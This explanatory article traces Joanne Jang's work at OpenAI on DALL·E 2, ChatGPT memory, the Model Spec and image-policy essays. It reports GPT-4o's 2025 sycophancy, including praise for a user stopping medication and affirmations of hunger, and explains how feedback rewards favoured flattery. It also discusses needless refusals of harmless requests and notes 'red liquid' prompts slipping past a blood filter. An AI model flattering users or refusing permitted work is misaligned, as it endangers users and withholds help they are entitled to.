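# Joanne Jang's career: DALL·E, model behavior at OpenAI, and OAI Labs

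## What did Joanne Jang do before she led model behavior at OpenAI?

Joanne Jang is a product manager who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 until 2026. She became the founding head of its model behavior team, which shaped the tone of the company's AI models, the values they express, what they decline to do and how they handle disputed subjects. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so even small choices about its behavior affect many people. Before leading the team, Jang worked on turning OpenAI's research into products, starting with the image generator DALL·E 2.

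A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, one fragment at a time. Prediction alone does not make a model helpful or polite, because the text contains all sorts of replies. Developers shape how the model responds to people through further training, called post-training. They show it examples of good answers, then have it produce its own, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

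Post-training strongly influences which requests a model refuses. During its development, GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. An early version offered general considerations for building a bomb but refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI had a model grade GPT-4's answers against a written rubric, and rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. The later version refused the bomb request and answered the cigarette question with a warning about smoking.

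A product manager at a research laboratory works between the people who build a model and the people who will use it. When researchers have a model that looks striking in a demonstration, someone has to decide who gets access, what it costs, which uses to forbid and what to fix first. Product managers usually do little of the underlying research, and in Jang's early work at OpenAI, other people invented and trained the models.

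### Stanford, Dropbox and Google Assistant

Jang earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and a master's in computer science at Stanford University, where she became interested in AI, according to an MIT Technology Review speaker biography. Her profile on The Org, a site that compiles company organization charts, lists the bachelor's degree as Mathematical and Computational Science, probably the formal name of the same degree.

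The Org is the only source for most of the rest of her early career. By its account, she began in 2013 as a congressional intern at the US House of Representatives, and she also interned at Apple, the Walt Disney Company and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At Stanford she was a teaching assistant for computer science courses. In 2017, on a software engineering fellowship from the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, she worked on analytics reports for business customers at Coursera, which sells online courses. She did contract engineering for Rimeto, which Slack acquired, and was a product manager at Dropbox. PrometheusRoot's *Joanne Jang*, a profile that cites no sources, adds that she built enterprise features at Dropbox. All of this is plausible, but such sites are weak evidence for exact titles and dates.

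Her job at Google is better documented. According to her MIT Technology Review biography, she worked in natural language understanding at Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, with a focus on "uncertainty modeling and conversational mechanics". Natural language understanding is the step at which software turns a sentence into something it can act on. Uncertainty modeling, in that setting, means estimating how likely it is that the software has understood correctly. If someone says "wake me at seven", the assistant may hear "eleven", and even if it hears correctly, the speaker could mean morning or evening. With a good estimate of the uncertainty, the assistant can set the alarm when one interpretation is very likely and ask a question when two are about equally likely. Conversational mechanics covers how an exchange works over several turns, such as how the assistant takes a correction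 ("no, eight") or works out what "it" refers to in a follow-up.

ChatGPT raises similar but harder problems. A question about the maximum dose of a drug may come from a nurse or from someone in danger, and the model has to reply with an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal without that information. Despite the similarity, Jang's biographies don't present the Google job as the origin of her later work.

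### Joining OpenAI and the DALL·E 2 preview

Jang probably joined OpenAI in December 2021, the date The Org gives for her job as a product manager there. PrometheusRoot gives only the year. If December is right, she arrived just as the company needed someone to do this kind of work. In late 2021, a small team in OpenAI's San Francisco office was trying out a new version of DALL·E, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. According to *Generative AI is changing everything* (Heaven, 2023), the team still had to figure out what to do with it.

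OpenAI had introduced the first DALL·E in January 2021. Its successor made images at four times the resolution, and evaluators who compared the two preferred the newer model 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for matching the caption, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*. The credits there list five people for the research advances, 21 people, including Jang, for engineering, design, product and prototyping, and another 19 under a heading that includes policy, safety and security. According to MIT Technology Review's biography, Jang was product lead, and she and her team were responsible for both turning the research into a usable tool and building its safeguards. The OpenAI credits suggest that several groups worked on the safeguards together, but they don't show which ones Jang herself designed.

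OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E 2 gradually so that it could learn from a small group's use first. The preview began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On May 18, in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems or its users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations of the content policy and closed the accounts responsible. Even if people had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flagged images and at most around 450 confirmed violations.

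These numbers are low, but they count only what was caught, among users OpenAI had chosen because it trusted them, so they are poor evidence of what a million strangers would do. Jang planned to expand access cautiously, adding up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist, and more as confidence in the safety system grew.

Meanwhile, she was showing the tool to artists. On June 15, at the electronic-art symposium ISEA2022, Jang and Summers presented *DALL·E 2, a new AI system that can create realistic images* (2022). The system could generate new pictures and edit existing ones, adding or removing objects while accounting for shadows and reflections.

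### Safeguards: faces, bias and forbidden subjects

The rules on faces changed most over the year. During the preview, OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Jang's May post linked the request to biases the model had inherited from its training data, and she believed the request had limited harm. OpenAI lifted it in June. In an email obtained by Motherboard, the company told testers they could now share realistic faces of people who do not exist, because of two new measures against deceptive images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* includes a tester's June 21 post about the change. By then DALL·E rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

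In September OpenAI also relaxed the ban on uploads. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports that the company let users upload and edit real people's faces, citing new detection and response techniques. Within about five months, OpenAI had gone from asking people to avoid a whole category of image to allowing most of it and trying to catch abuse. Jang defended a similar shift in 2025, when OpenAI loosened its policy for a later image generator.

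Bias was harder to address with rules. In an NPR interview that ran as Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022), Jang compared training the model to showing a child hundreds of millions of flash cards. After enough pictures of people doing yoga, the child learns to associate yoga with certain poses and a mat. In the same way, a child whose "nurse" cards mostly show women will learn to associate nurses with women. Early on, DALL·E drew only women for "nurse" and mostly white men for "lawyer".

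Jang told NPR that after OpenAI removed sexual images from DALL·E's training data as a safeguard, women appeared significantly less often in the model's pictures, presumably because so many of the removed images showed women.

Shortly before the wider release, OpenAI responded with a technique for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published by OpenAI, reports that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The company gave no starting rate, so the result could be a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI applied the technique at the system level, when a prompt came in, which suggests that it corrected the output without changing the model's learned associations.

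The content policy banned violent, adult and political images, including pictures of ballot boxes and protests. Some of these rules were easy to get around. DALL·E blocked images of blood, but a user could type "red liquid" and get much the same picture. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that people would find ways around the rules and that the tool could be "disinformation on steroids". Other academics objected that outsiders could not find the causes of the stereotypes because OpenAI kept its training data secret. Jang did not present the rules as finished, and she gave "a lot of unknown unknowns" as the reason for expanding in steps.

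### The beta and the growth in users

On July 20, 2022, OpenAI moved DALL·E from research preview to beta, began inviting 1 million people from the waitlist, and started charging for credits beyond a free allowance. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which returned four images. Users could also sell the images they made, including those from the preview period.

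By this point, Jang had heard about uses well outside digital art. She told NPR that surgeons were showing patients what their bodies might look like after an operation, and that Alzheimer's researchers thought the images might help people recover memories.

OpenAI started with 200 invited users in April and dropped the waitlist in September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The timeline at the end of that post now dates several steps of the rollout a month too early. An archived copy of the post from OpenAI (2022) puts the beta in July, which matches the company's dated announcement. By November 3 there were 3 million users making 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). The API let developers build the model into their own apps,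 and it had built-in filters for things like hate symbols and gore.

### GPT-4, the chat API and speech

Jang's next large project was GPT-4, where she was product co-lead with Angela Jiang. OpenAI credited her under deployment, the work of getting a finished model to users. It credited a separate group, which did not include Jang, for training the model's refusals, so her later responsibility for how models refuse was a change of role.

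She had a similar role in GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists her among seven people under launch partners, product and deployment management. OpenAI's contributor list for o1, a 2024 reasoning model, does not include her, but it has no heading for product managers, so her absence is weak evidence that she did not work on the model.

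The evidence that Jang worked on two other projects is weak. PrometheusRoot credits her with work on the chat API, which lets developers build on the models behind ChatGPT, and on text-to-speech, which reads written replies aloud. Happenstance, a machine-generated profile, also links her to chat and voice features. Neither source describes her role, and both may draw on the same material.

### How ChatGPT's memory worked

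Her part in ChatGPT's memory is much better documented. Before February 2024, ChatGPT could follow standing instructions but did not carry over what users had told it in other chats. On February 13, OpenAI began testing a feature that did, with hundreds of thousands of its 100 million weekly users. Jang demonstrated it for Bloomberg. *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (Metz, 2024) reports that she entered three facts about a child in separate chats: the girl would soon turn five, loved jellyfish and liked pink. In a fourth chat, Jang asked only for a birthday card, and ChatGPT produced a pink one with pink jellyfish and the correct age.

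ChatGPT did this by keeping notes. Every conversation starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not normally see. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that this prompt now described a tool named "bio". When a user asked ChatGPT to remember something, or when the model picked out a detail worth keeping, it sent a short note to that tool. The software stored the note and added it to the text the model received in later conversations. The model itself did not change. It could draw jellyfish on the card because that text included a sentence about jellyfish.

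Liam Fedus, an OpenAI research scientist, told Metz that the notepad would hold a couple of thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. That is about 1,500 words. Users could read the notes, delete them one at a time or all at once, or turn the feature off. In launch text that Silicon Republic reproduced, OpenAI warned that deleting a chat did not delete the notes saved from it, because they were stored separately.

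Jang said that OpenAI had designed the feature to refuse to save passwords, passport numbers and similar data. OpenAI treated other saved details as ordinary conversation data, which it could use for training unless the user had opted out. It is harder to decide whether ChatGPT should save, unasked, an illness or a divorce that a user mentions in passing. That decision is as much about how the model should behave as about data storage. In a June 2025 update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI announced that free users' chats would draw on their recent conversations as well as saved details.

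By the time of the memory launch, Jang's job had already moved toward model behavior. Metz described her as a product lead who focused on how OpenAI's models respond to people. In 2024 she appeared on the podcast Product Rising, and Women In Product introduced her in the episode listing as the person who "leads product for model behavior at OpenAI".

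## What did Jang do as head of model behavior?

Jang traced her approach to model behavior to 2022, when she was trying out an unreleased version of ChatGPT. She asked it to rewrite a simple post, and it replied that it would not, "no matter how you ask". She told TIME (2025) that the experience had "radicalized" her into seeing the model itself as the product. On that view, a pointless refusal is a product defect.

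No founding date for the model behavior team is public, nor is a formal account of why OpenAI set it up. The team probably existed by 2024. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), Jason Wolfe, a researcher on the company's alignment team, recalled that Jang was head of model behavior when work on the Model Spec began in 2024. In May 2024, however, The Verge called her a product manager and NPR called her a model lead. By March 2025 she was publicly leading model behavior, and by June her title was "model behavior & policy".

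Jang's team had roughly 14 researchers in August 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, which describes Jang as its founding leader. Wolfe said in 2026 that hundreds of researchers at OpenAI were involved in model behavior and safety training, so a change in how ChatGPT talked was rarely the work of Jang's team alone. Most of what is publicly known about the team's work concerns GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025.

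### From a judgment to a released model

Suppose a user writes, "The Earth is flat." Although the facts are not in doubt, the model could agree, briefly correct the user, lay out the evidence at length, or ask whether the user is joking. The message doesn't show whether the user is a convinced believer, a child repeating something from a video, or a novelist trying out a character's line. Wolfe ran into this problem when his child asked ChatGPT whether Santa Claus was real. The model gave a vague answer, as OpenAI intended, in case a child was asking.

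Someone has to decide which reply is best, then write a rule that also covers other cases. OpenAI publishes these rules in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The defaults in the first version included taking an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. These two defaults conflict slightly in the case of the flat-Earth user, because the model should state the truth but not try to persuade the user of it. The second version was more explicit about correction. According to The Verge's *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*, the model should politely correct a false statement in a question and give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question.

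The rule also needs exceptions. Under the spec's "chain of command", OpenAI's instructions outrank those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions outrank users'. But OpenAI gives most of its own guidance a low rank so that users can override it. Truthfulness is harder to override than tone. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user can change the model's factual stance only with an explicit instruction. The model should therefore give the best case for a flat Earth to a student who asks for it to practice for a debate, but should still correct a user who merely sounds certain that the Earth is flat.

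Researchers then have to train the model to follow the rule. One post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores answers using people's judgments. In this case, people might prefer a short, friendly correction to both agreement and a lecture. Wolfe pointed out that it is hard to tell what such data teaches the model, and that a change of policy can mean collecting the data again. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the policies themselves so that it can reason about how they apply before answering.

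To test the result, researchers could present the claim as a neutral question, as a confident statement, as a statement from a user who claims to have a physics degree, and as an open request to role-play. Only the role-play should change the model's stance. If an answer breaks the rule, they usually adjust the training, but sometimes the answer turns out to be better than the rule, and they may change the rule instead. These tests and adjustments can't make the model perfectly reliable, partly because its output is somewhat random.

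Most of this detail comes from accounts OpenAI gave in March 2026, after Jang had left the team, so the process may have been less developed in her time. The order of the steps also varies, and Wolfe said researchers often change the training first and then check that the spec still describes what they intend.

### The first Model Spec

Jang and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman started the Model Spec project in 2024 to write a public document describing how the company's models should behave. Wolfe soon joined and helped write the first version, a draft of about 10 pages that OpenAI released on May 8. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* illustrates why simple rules fall short. A security company may want a model to write phishing emails so that it can train software to catch them, but scammers could use the same emails.

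Jang told The Verge that the spec would help people distinguish intended behavior from bugs. When ChatGPT refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI wanted that refusal or training produced it by accident. Once the rules are public, people can report accidental refusals and dispute the rules behind intended ones. Jang also hoped for more precise arguments about the rules themselves, such as "whose law" models should follow.

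*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a rule-by-rule commentary on the forum LessWrong, approved of publishing a spec but objected to a single rule on dangerous information that covered both weapons of mass destruction and self-harm. It proposed separate rules, because one needs to be much harder to get around than the other.

The press paid more attention to what the draft said about sexual content. OpenAI had written that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow "not safe for work" content, including erotica and extreme gore, in age-appropriate contexts. Jang discussed the passage with NPR's Allyn (2024), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*. In one of the draft's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model declines. Jang said that perhaps the model should write the story, as a form of creative expression,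 and that the same principle might extend to images and video that were neither abusive nor illegal. She ruled out deepfakes, meaning fake sexual images of real people, without exception.

Jang said OpenAI was not trying to create pornography, but that whether users might one day make it "depends on your definition of porn". A company spokesperson was firmer, telling Quartz that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography".

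Outside experts disagreed about the risk. Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, told Allyn that the harm might outweigh the benefit, especially with images and video, which bad actors would quickly exploit. She thought erotic text was less dangerous, though romance scammers might use it. Renee DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory also saw serious risks but preferred a company that offered legal material "with safety in mind" to open-source models without safeguards. Li's distinction suggests that OpenAI could have relaxed its rules for text and kept them for images.

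OpenAI moved slowly on adult content, which the 2025 revision of the spec still described as something to explore. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). Jang had argued for considering such a change, but she had left the model behavior team by then.

### The February 2025 revision

OpenAI published a new version of the spec on February 12, 2025, several times longer than the previous one. The Verge counted 63 pages, while TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* gives a figure about three times as high. The counts probably differ because the spec is a web document and its length in pages depends on the layout. Jang worried that few people would have time to work through the nuances.

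The new version put more emphasis on what OpenAI called intellectual freedom. A model asked whether to raise taxes on the rich should analyze the question instead of avoiding it. It should also translate a sentence about drugs from English into German, because translating sensitive material is different from creating it. One test case came from a controversy over Google's chatbot, which had answered that it would be wrong to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympian, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI wanted its model to conclude that preventing mass deaths was more important.

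Jang told The Verge that no single set of behavior standards would please everyone, which is why users and developers could change many of the defaults. She expected the document to be "spicy", but thought the public could handle the arguments her colleagues were having in private.

Jang helped start the spec and became one of its main public voices, but she was not its sole author. Laurentia Romaniuk, another member of the model behavior team, presented the revision to The Verge with Jang, and Wolfe continued to work on the spec after the first version. OpenAI said in 2026 that dozens of people had contributed text, that anyone at the company could propose changes, and that a broad group from different departments approved them.

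OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also described the company's first attempts to measure whether its models followed the document. OpenAI had used models and expert reviewers to collect difficult prompts for the different principles. Its models did significantly better on these prompts than its best system from the previous May. OpenAI attributed most of the gain to better training but acknowledged that some might come from changes in the rules. It was also running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and model behavior. It gave up its copyright in the new version so that other developers could use or adapt the text.

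That same month, Jang publicly asked users for examples of refusals they considered unjustified. A company can easily miss these, because a nurse who gets no answer to a reasonable question about a drug will probably just look elsewhere, while a harmful answer can become a news story. Complaints help a company find such refusals, but they come from the people most willing to complain, so they don't measure how often a model refuses without good reason.

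### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

The February spec also contained an instruction not to be sycophantic. Jang told The Verge that users should not have to "carefully engineer their prompt" to keep the model from simply agreeing with them. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o whose sycophancy was far worse than simple agreement.

The update went out on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users noticed quickly. In an example from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), a user wrote that he was going to stop taking his medication, and ChatGPT replied that it was "so proud" of him. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. The model's replies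 included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew," according to the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

Altman acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28, three days after the release.

In a brief first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On May 2, it explained more fully that the update had combined several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the model's data, that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's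 early assessment, which Willison also quotes, was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

Adding a reward signal, a source of the scores used in post-training, can end up rewarding flattery even if nobody has decided to. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the primary signal counts for 90% of the total and users' ratings for the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If the primary signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though the ratings are the same. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

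Jang answered questions about the episode on Reddit that week. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, she said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Her colleague Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior. A company can change a system message, also called a system prompt, without retraining the model. The message may have been part of the problem, but OpenAI's longer explanation focused on training.

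OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had no specific test for it before releasing the update and had not told its hands-on testers to look for it. Some of those testers still reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. TIME attributes that decision to the company and does not name a person or team.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TIME that a company may say it cares deeply about avoiding a behavior without checking for it. Jang largely conceded the point, saying that the spec had the right rule but "we did not have robust enough evaluations back then to catch that." OpenAI was now trying to devise tests for every principle in the spec. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of the spec as possible.

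Other critics thought inadequate testing was only part of the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive who was by then Shopify's chief technology officer, said that OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to flatter people because they reacted badly to honest descriptions of their personalities. The Decoder also argued that a company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to avoid answers that annoy its users, and that withdrawing one update does not remove that reason.

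OpenAI replied that the flattery was unintended and came from giving too much weight to users' immediate reactions. In 2026 it also cited the spec's commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The quick withdrawal supports OpenAI's claim that it did not want a model this sycophantic. But the critics were right that it had trained the model partly on approval. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, and people often like agreement. The commitment doesn't remove the commercial pressure, and outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI weighs its reward signals.

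In June, after the withdrawal, the New York Times reported that conversations with ChatGPT had dangerously distorted some users' sense of reality. OpenAI hired a forensic psychiatrist, added reminders for people in very long chats, and had ChatGPT avoid giving definitive answers about personal decisions. Jang told TIME, "One of the learnings is that there are no such things as minor updates."

### The TIME100 AI profile

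TIME included Jang in its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, under "Thinkers". Harry Booth's profile draws on a July 23 interview and includes a disclosure that TIME has a technology agreement with OpenAI. The profile still gives almost as much space to the sycophancy episode as to Jang's philosophy.

Jang described her work as helping users reach their goals unless doing so would cause harm or infringe on other people's freedom. Booth tested that principle against the image generator that OpenAI had added to GPT-4o in March, under a looser policy that Jang had defended in an essay. People had used it to make pictures of Adolf Hitler and the September 11 attacks in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli, and the White House had posted one of a crying immigrant under arrest. Jang said she and her colleagues might personally wish people weren't using the tool for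 such things, but that it was not their job to be "the gatekeepers".

When TIME tried to reproduce the images on August 12, the model refused. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tightened its policy or the model had misapplied it. Jang had hoped the Model Spec would reduce this kind of confusion.

Booth also asked how much influence the Trump administration had had on OpenAI's looser limits. "None," Jang said. Elon Musk had repeatedly called the company "woke", and in July the president had signed an order requiring developers to remove bias from their models to qualify for federal contracts. The timing partly supports Jang's answer, since OpenAI had let DALL·E users edit real faces in 2022 and had raised the possibility of allowing erotica in May 2024, months before the election, but politics may still have affected the pace of later changes.

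The profile described Jang as OpenAI's head of model behavior shortly before she left the role. In August, the company's chief research officer told staff that Jang's team would join the larger Post Training group and that she would move to a new project.

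## What did Jang argue in her public essays?

Jang explained her thinking at greatest length in Reservoir Samples, her rarely updated Substack newsletter. Reletter's May 2026 index entry for the newsletter lists three posts. In the oldest, from about 2021, she explains that the blog will collect random samples from her stream of consciousness. The name is a pun on reservoir sampling, a method for drawing a fair random sample from a data stream of unknown length. The other two posts are essays from March and June 2025.

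Both essays open with her job at OpenAI and switch between "I" and "we", so it is unclear whether she is speaking for herself or the company. Altman and OpenAI both reposted the March essay. In BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025), Chris Smith asked why it wasn't on OpenAI's own blog if it was the company's position. Jang defends OpenAI's policies with her own arguments, and outsiders can't tell how much those arguments influenced the company's decisions.

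### The case against blanket refusals

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI released an image generator built into GPT-4o. It could produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones, and OpenAI acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) that these abilities brought new risks. Within two days, Jang published *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) to explain why OpenAI had loosened its rules despite those risks.

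She wrote that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Blanket refusals exclude a whole category of requests, such as any picture of a public figure, whatever the user's purpose. They are easy to write and enforce, while a more precise rule requires the model to tell a parody of a senator from a fake photograph of the senator taking a bribe.

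Jang argued that a laboratory's staff should not be "the arbiters" of what people may create, because after every launch they discover uses they had never imagined, and others that seem obvious in hindsight. She also thought they undervalued small pleasures. She and her colleagues often caught themselves asking whether anyone needed better memes when people could use the same memes to hurt others. Jang considered the question flawed because it requires people to justify an ordinary joke against a hypothetical worst case.

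She then considered the benefits lost when a model refuses to make a harmless picture. These losses are harder to notice than a harmful picture because there is nothing to point to. Some people call them "invisible graveyards", a phrase from arguments about deaths caused by drug regulators' delays, but Jang found it too morbid for this purpose.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule blocks 1,000 requests, of which 10 would have led to harmful pictures. Someone who looks only at those 10 will think the rule a success. Jang argued that harmless requests, like the other 990, count too. But if each harmful picture does more than 99 times as much damage as a harmless one does good, the rule is still worth keeping. Jang gave no figures for the harm or the benefit. The benefits also go mostly to the user, while much of the harm can fall on the person in the picture.

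### Her four cases

Public figures were the most disputed case. According to OpenAI's system card, which Willison quotes in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, DALL·E had tried to block all pictures of public figures. The new generator could depict adult public figures, but OpenAI tried to block photorealistic pictures of those who were minors. Adults could ask OpenAI to put them on an opt-out list. Jang wrote that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, and that a list let anyone its models could depict choose for themselves.

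Jang's second case was content that the model had wrongly treated as offensive. Without clear guidelines, it had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. These refusals implied that something was wrong with being heavy or looking Asian. OpenAI now tried to separate its staff's discomfort from the potential for real harm. This is her best example, because the refusal itself was insulting. Still, a bully could use the same edit to mock a classmate, and the model often lacks information about what a picture is for.

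Hate symbols raise the same problem. A complete ban on swastikas would block a history lesson along with a neo-Nazi poster. Jang wrote that OpenAI was still improving its technical methods for finding and refusing harmful uses when it loosened the policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, which describes an April 2026 image model, lists three layers of such tools. Text classifiers check a request before generation starts, image classifiers check uploaded pictures, and a last step checks the finished image before the user sees it. In principle, the last step can catch a harmful picture that came from a harmless-sounding prompt, like the "red liquid" that got around DALL·E 2's ban on blood.

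Jang reversed her priorities whenever a decision involved people under 18. In those cases, OpenAI "decided to play it safe" and chose stronger protections. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*, the company also strengthened its safeguards for images of children. Jang did not ask which benefits these limits might prevent. She was evidently willing to accept broad rules where she thought the possible harm was serious enough.

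### Objections to the opt-out

With an opt-out, the person depicted has to learn that the list exists, find it and ask to join. By then the pictures may already be circulating. Smith asked in BGR, "Where? How? Where is the list?" He also asked why OpenAI had not announced it before the launch. Two weeks later, Kieran Lindsay (2025) of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) observed that Australian politicians had apparently either decided against opting out or not heard that they could.

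An opt-out list probably helps private people even less. A model can draw a film star from her name because it has learned from many pictures of her, but someone who wants a fake picture of a former classmate would upload a photograph. One reader commented under Jang's essay to ask about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

Jang had mentioned satire as one reason rules for public figures are difficult. Smith replied that cartoonists never needed ChatGPT and that people recognize a cartoon as satire. He worried that pictures nobody could tell from real photographs could manipulate public opinion. His distinction suggests a narrower rule that would allow caricatures but block photorealistic pictures of real people in invented scenes. That rule would fit Jang's own approach. An opt-out list can't separate the two kinds of picture, and it lets politicians avoid being satirized, which conflicts with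 the creative freedom she had in mind.

Jang expected people to say that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards. She replied that this was unfair to a team that had researched and debated the rules at length and felt "genuine love & care" for users. That answers a charge of carelessness, but a careful team can still adopt a policy that protects people less. A better reply was a saying she got from her colleague Jason Kwon: ships are safest in the harbor and the safest model refuses everything, but that isn't what ships or models are for. If refusing everything is absurd, more refusals can't always mean a better safety standard, but the saying doesn't help decide which refusals to drop.

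She also promised that the policies would change in response to feedback, and called this the point of releasing a product in stages. This works well for mistaken refusals, because the user can try again once OpenAI fixes the rule, but less well for deepfakes, because the company can't recall a picture that has already spread.

In a post linking to Jang's essay, Willison (2025) wrote that he found OpenAI's more relaxed approach reassuring. When the company had the only models worth using, it had felt to him as though San Francisco's values, which he partly shared, "were being pushed on the entire world". The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that OpenAI had other reasons for the change, because Elon Musk's company xAI already offered an image generator with almost no restrictions and AI companies were under political pressure to be "less woke". Competition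 could have prompted the change even if Jang believed her argument.

The Decoder also pointed out that she did not discuss copyright. OpenAI blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed studios' styles, and users were posting imitations of Studio Ghibli all over the internet. Artists, like the people in deepfakes, can be harmed by pictures that other people enjoy making, and an argument about what users may create needs to take them into account.

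### Why people bond with a system that answers back

After writing about what people make with ChatGPT, Jang turned to how they feel about it in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (June 2025). The essay begins with users' reports that talking to ChatGPT feels like talking to "someone". They thanked it, confided in it and sometimes described it as alive.

Jang linked people's feelings about ChatGPT to an old habit of treating objects like people. People name their cars and feel sorry for a robot vacuum stuck under the furniture, and she and her mother had waved goodbye to a Waymo, a driverless taxi. But ChatGPT also replies to its users. It can recall what they have said, partly through the memory feature Jang had helped launch, and it can match their tone and write things that read as empathy. That steady attention can feel like company to someone who is lonely or upset, and Jang called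 the needs behind this real.

Jang worried that if very many people left more of the listening and soothing to systems that are "infinitely patient and positive", they might come to expect different things from one another and find it easier to withdraw from difficult human relationships. She did not mention OpenAI's commercial interest in this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, a leaked strategy paper showed that the company regarded human interaction as a long-term competitor to interaction with AI.

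### Two senses of consciousness

Some users describe ChatGPT as alive, which raises the question of whether it is conscious. Jang split this into two questions. The first, ontological consciousness, is whether the model is in fact conscious. She noted that answers range from a flat no to a full yes, with some people placing AI on a spectrum along with plants and jellyfish. The second, perceived consciousness, is how conscious the model seems to the person using it. One person may see it as a calculator, while another sees it as alive and cares about it.

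The answers can differ, since a chatbot without any experience could seem alive, and a conscious system could seem like a calculator if it only ever returned numbers. Jang added that even people who are certain that AI is not conscious can become deeply attached to it. This important observation also exposes a problem with her definition, which conflates how alive a model seems with how attached the user is. The two are different, since readers cry over characters in novels without believing that they exist.

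Jang gave two main reasons for prioritizing perceived consciousness. She did not think science could settle whether models are actually conscious without clear, falsifiable tests, whereas social scientists could study how conscious models seem to people. She also considered the effect on users' well-being most pressing, and OpenAI could do something about it. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) later argued similarly for shifting attention to questions researchers can answer.

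This is a sensible way to choose a research project, but the ontological question is no less important, because if a model could suffer, that would matter even if nobody noticed. Jang acknowledged that debates about models' welfare and moral status would arrive sooner than expected, but she thought they would arise from how conscious the models seemed.

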